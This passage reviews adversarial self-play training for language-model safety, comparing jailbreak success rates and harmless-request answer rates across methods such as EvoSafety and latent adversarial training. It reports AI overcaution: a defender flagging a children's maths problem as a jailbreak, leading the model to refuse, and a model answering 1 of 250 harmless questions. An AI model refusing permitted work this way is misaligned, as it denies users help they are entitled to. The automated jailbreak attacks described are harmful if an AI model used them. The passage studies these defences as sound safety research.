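Both the attacker and the defender improved a great deal when measured against a fixed opponent, even though attack success moved only from 55.81% for the first pair to 49.82% for the last. The final defender cut the strongest attacker's success rate almost in half, but that attacker still succeeded about half the time.

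In Zhang and colleagues' own tests of EvoSafety, the finished defender blocked most attacks. They used only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended models, so the starting success rate was 100%. With the defender, an average of 11.6% still succeeded, compared with 19.9% for the best alternative, which also trains attacker and defender together. Averaged over three larger models, the rate was 6.5% for kinds of attack that EvoSafety had drawn on in training, 10.3% for its own attacker, and 18.1% for a method it had not drawn on. Much of the resistance therefore carried over to the unfamiliar method, although attacks succeeded nearly three times as often as with the familiar ones. The researchers did not test a version with a fixed attacker, so the results can't show how much the alternating training contributed.

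### Refusing harmless requests

The easiest way to get a low attack success rate is to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues compared their self-play method with latent adversarial training, an earlier defence, on the same Llama model. Latent adversarial training lowered the success rate of HarmBench's attacks from 25.9% to 2.3%, but the model then answered only 1 of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 231. Self-play did not get close to 2.3% without the same over-refusal.

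Versions of self-play on Llama show a less extreme form of the same trade-off. The table uses WildJailbreak, which contains both disguised harmful requests and harmless ones written to look harmful:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% |
| Self-play, with private reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% |
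| Self-play, with reasoning and ordinary conversations | 21.4% | 93.6% |
| Fixed prompts, with reasoning and ordinary conversations | 25.9% | 94.1% |

In the first self-play version, the model answered immediately. In the others, each side reasoned privately before writing, which seems to have helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding ordinary conversations helped further. Each change also let more attacks through, so a low attack success rate is impressive only if the model still answers most harmless requests.

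Training against an attacker that improves during training only slightly reduced the share of harmless requests that most models answered. Compared with fixed training, the share was half a percentage point lower for Llama and about two points lower for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. In a version of Llama with its original safety training removed, self-play lowered attack success from 43.2% to 24.0%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 89.4% to 80.6%.

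EvoSafety's defender also became too cautious when it trained only on attacks. Given a school-level word problem about children chasing an ice cream truck, it warned of an attempt to get round the safety rules and told the larger model to refuse. The larger model refused, although it had solved the problem without the warning. Zhang and colleagues therefore added harmless maths problems to the training and rewarded the defender when the larger model still answered them correctly.

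Other methods also offset the incentive to refuse. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) turns each successful attack into a training example in which a short refusal is preferred to the harmful answer. These examples alone would reward refusing, so the training also includes harmless requests, for which the original model's answer is preferred to a refusal.

The choice of harmless requests affects both the training and the test. With maths problems included among these requests, EvoSafety lowered the larger models' accuracy on standard maths and general-knowledge tests by only 0.3 points on average. But few of those test questions resemble attacks, so the results don't show whether the defender would let through harmless questions that do, such as how to kill a frozen computer program or a novelist's question about poisons.
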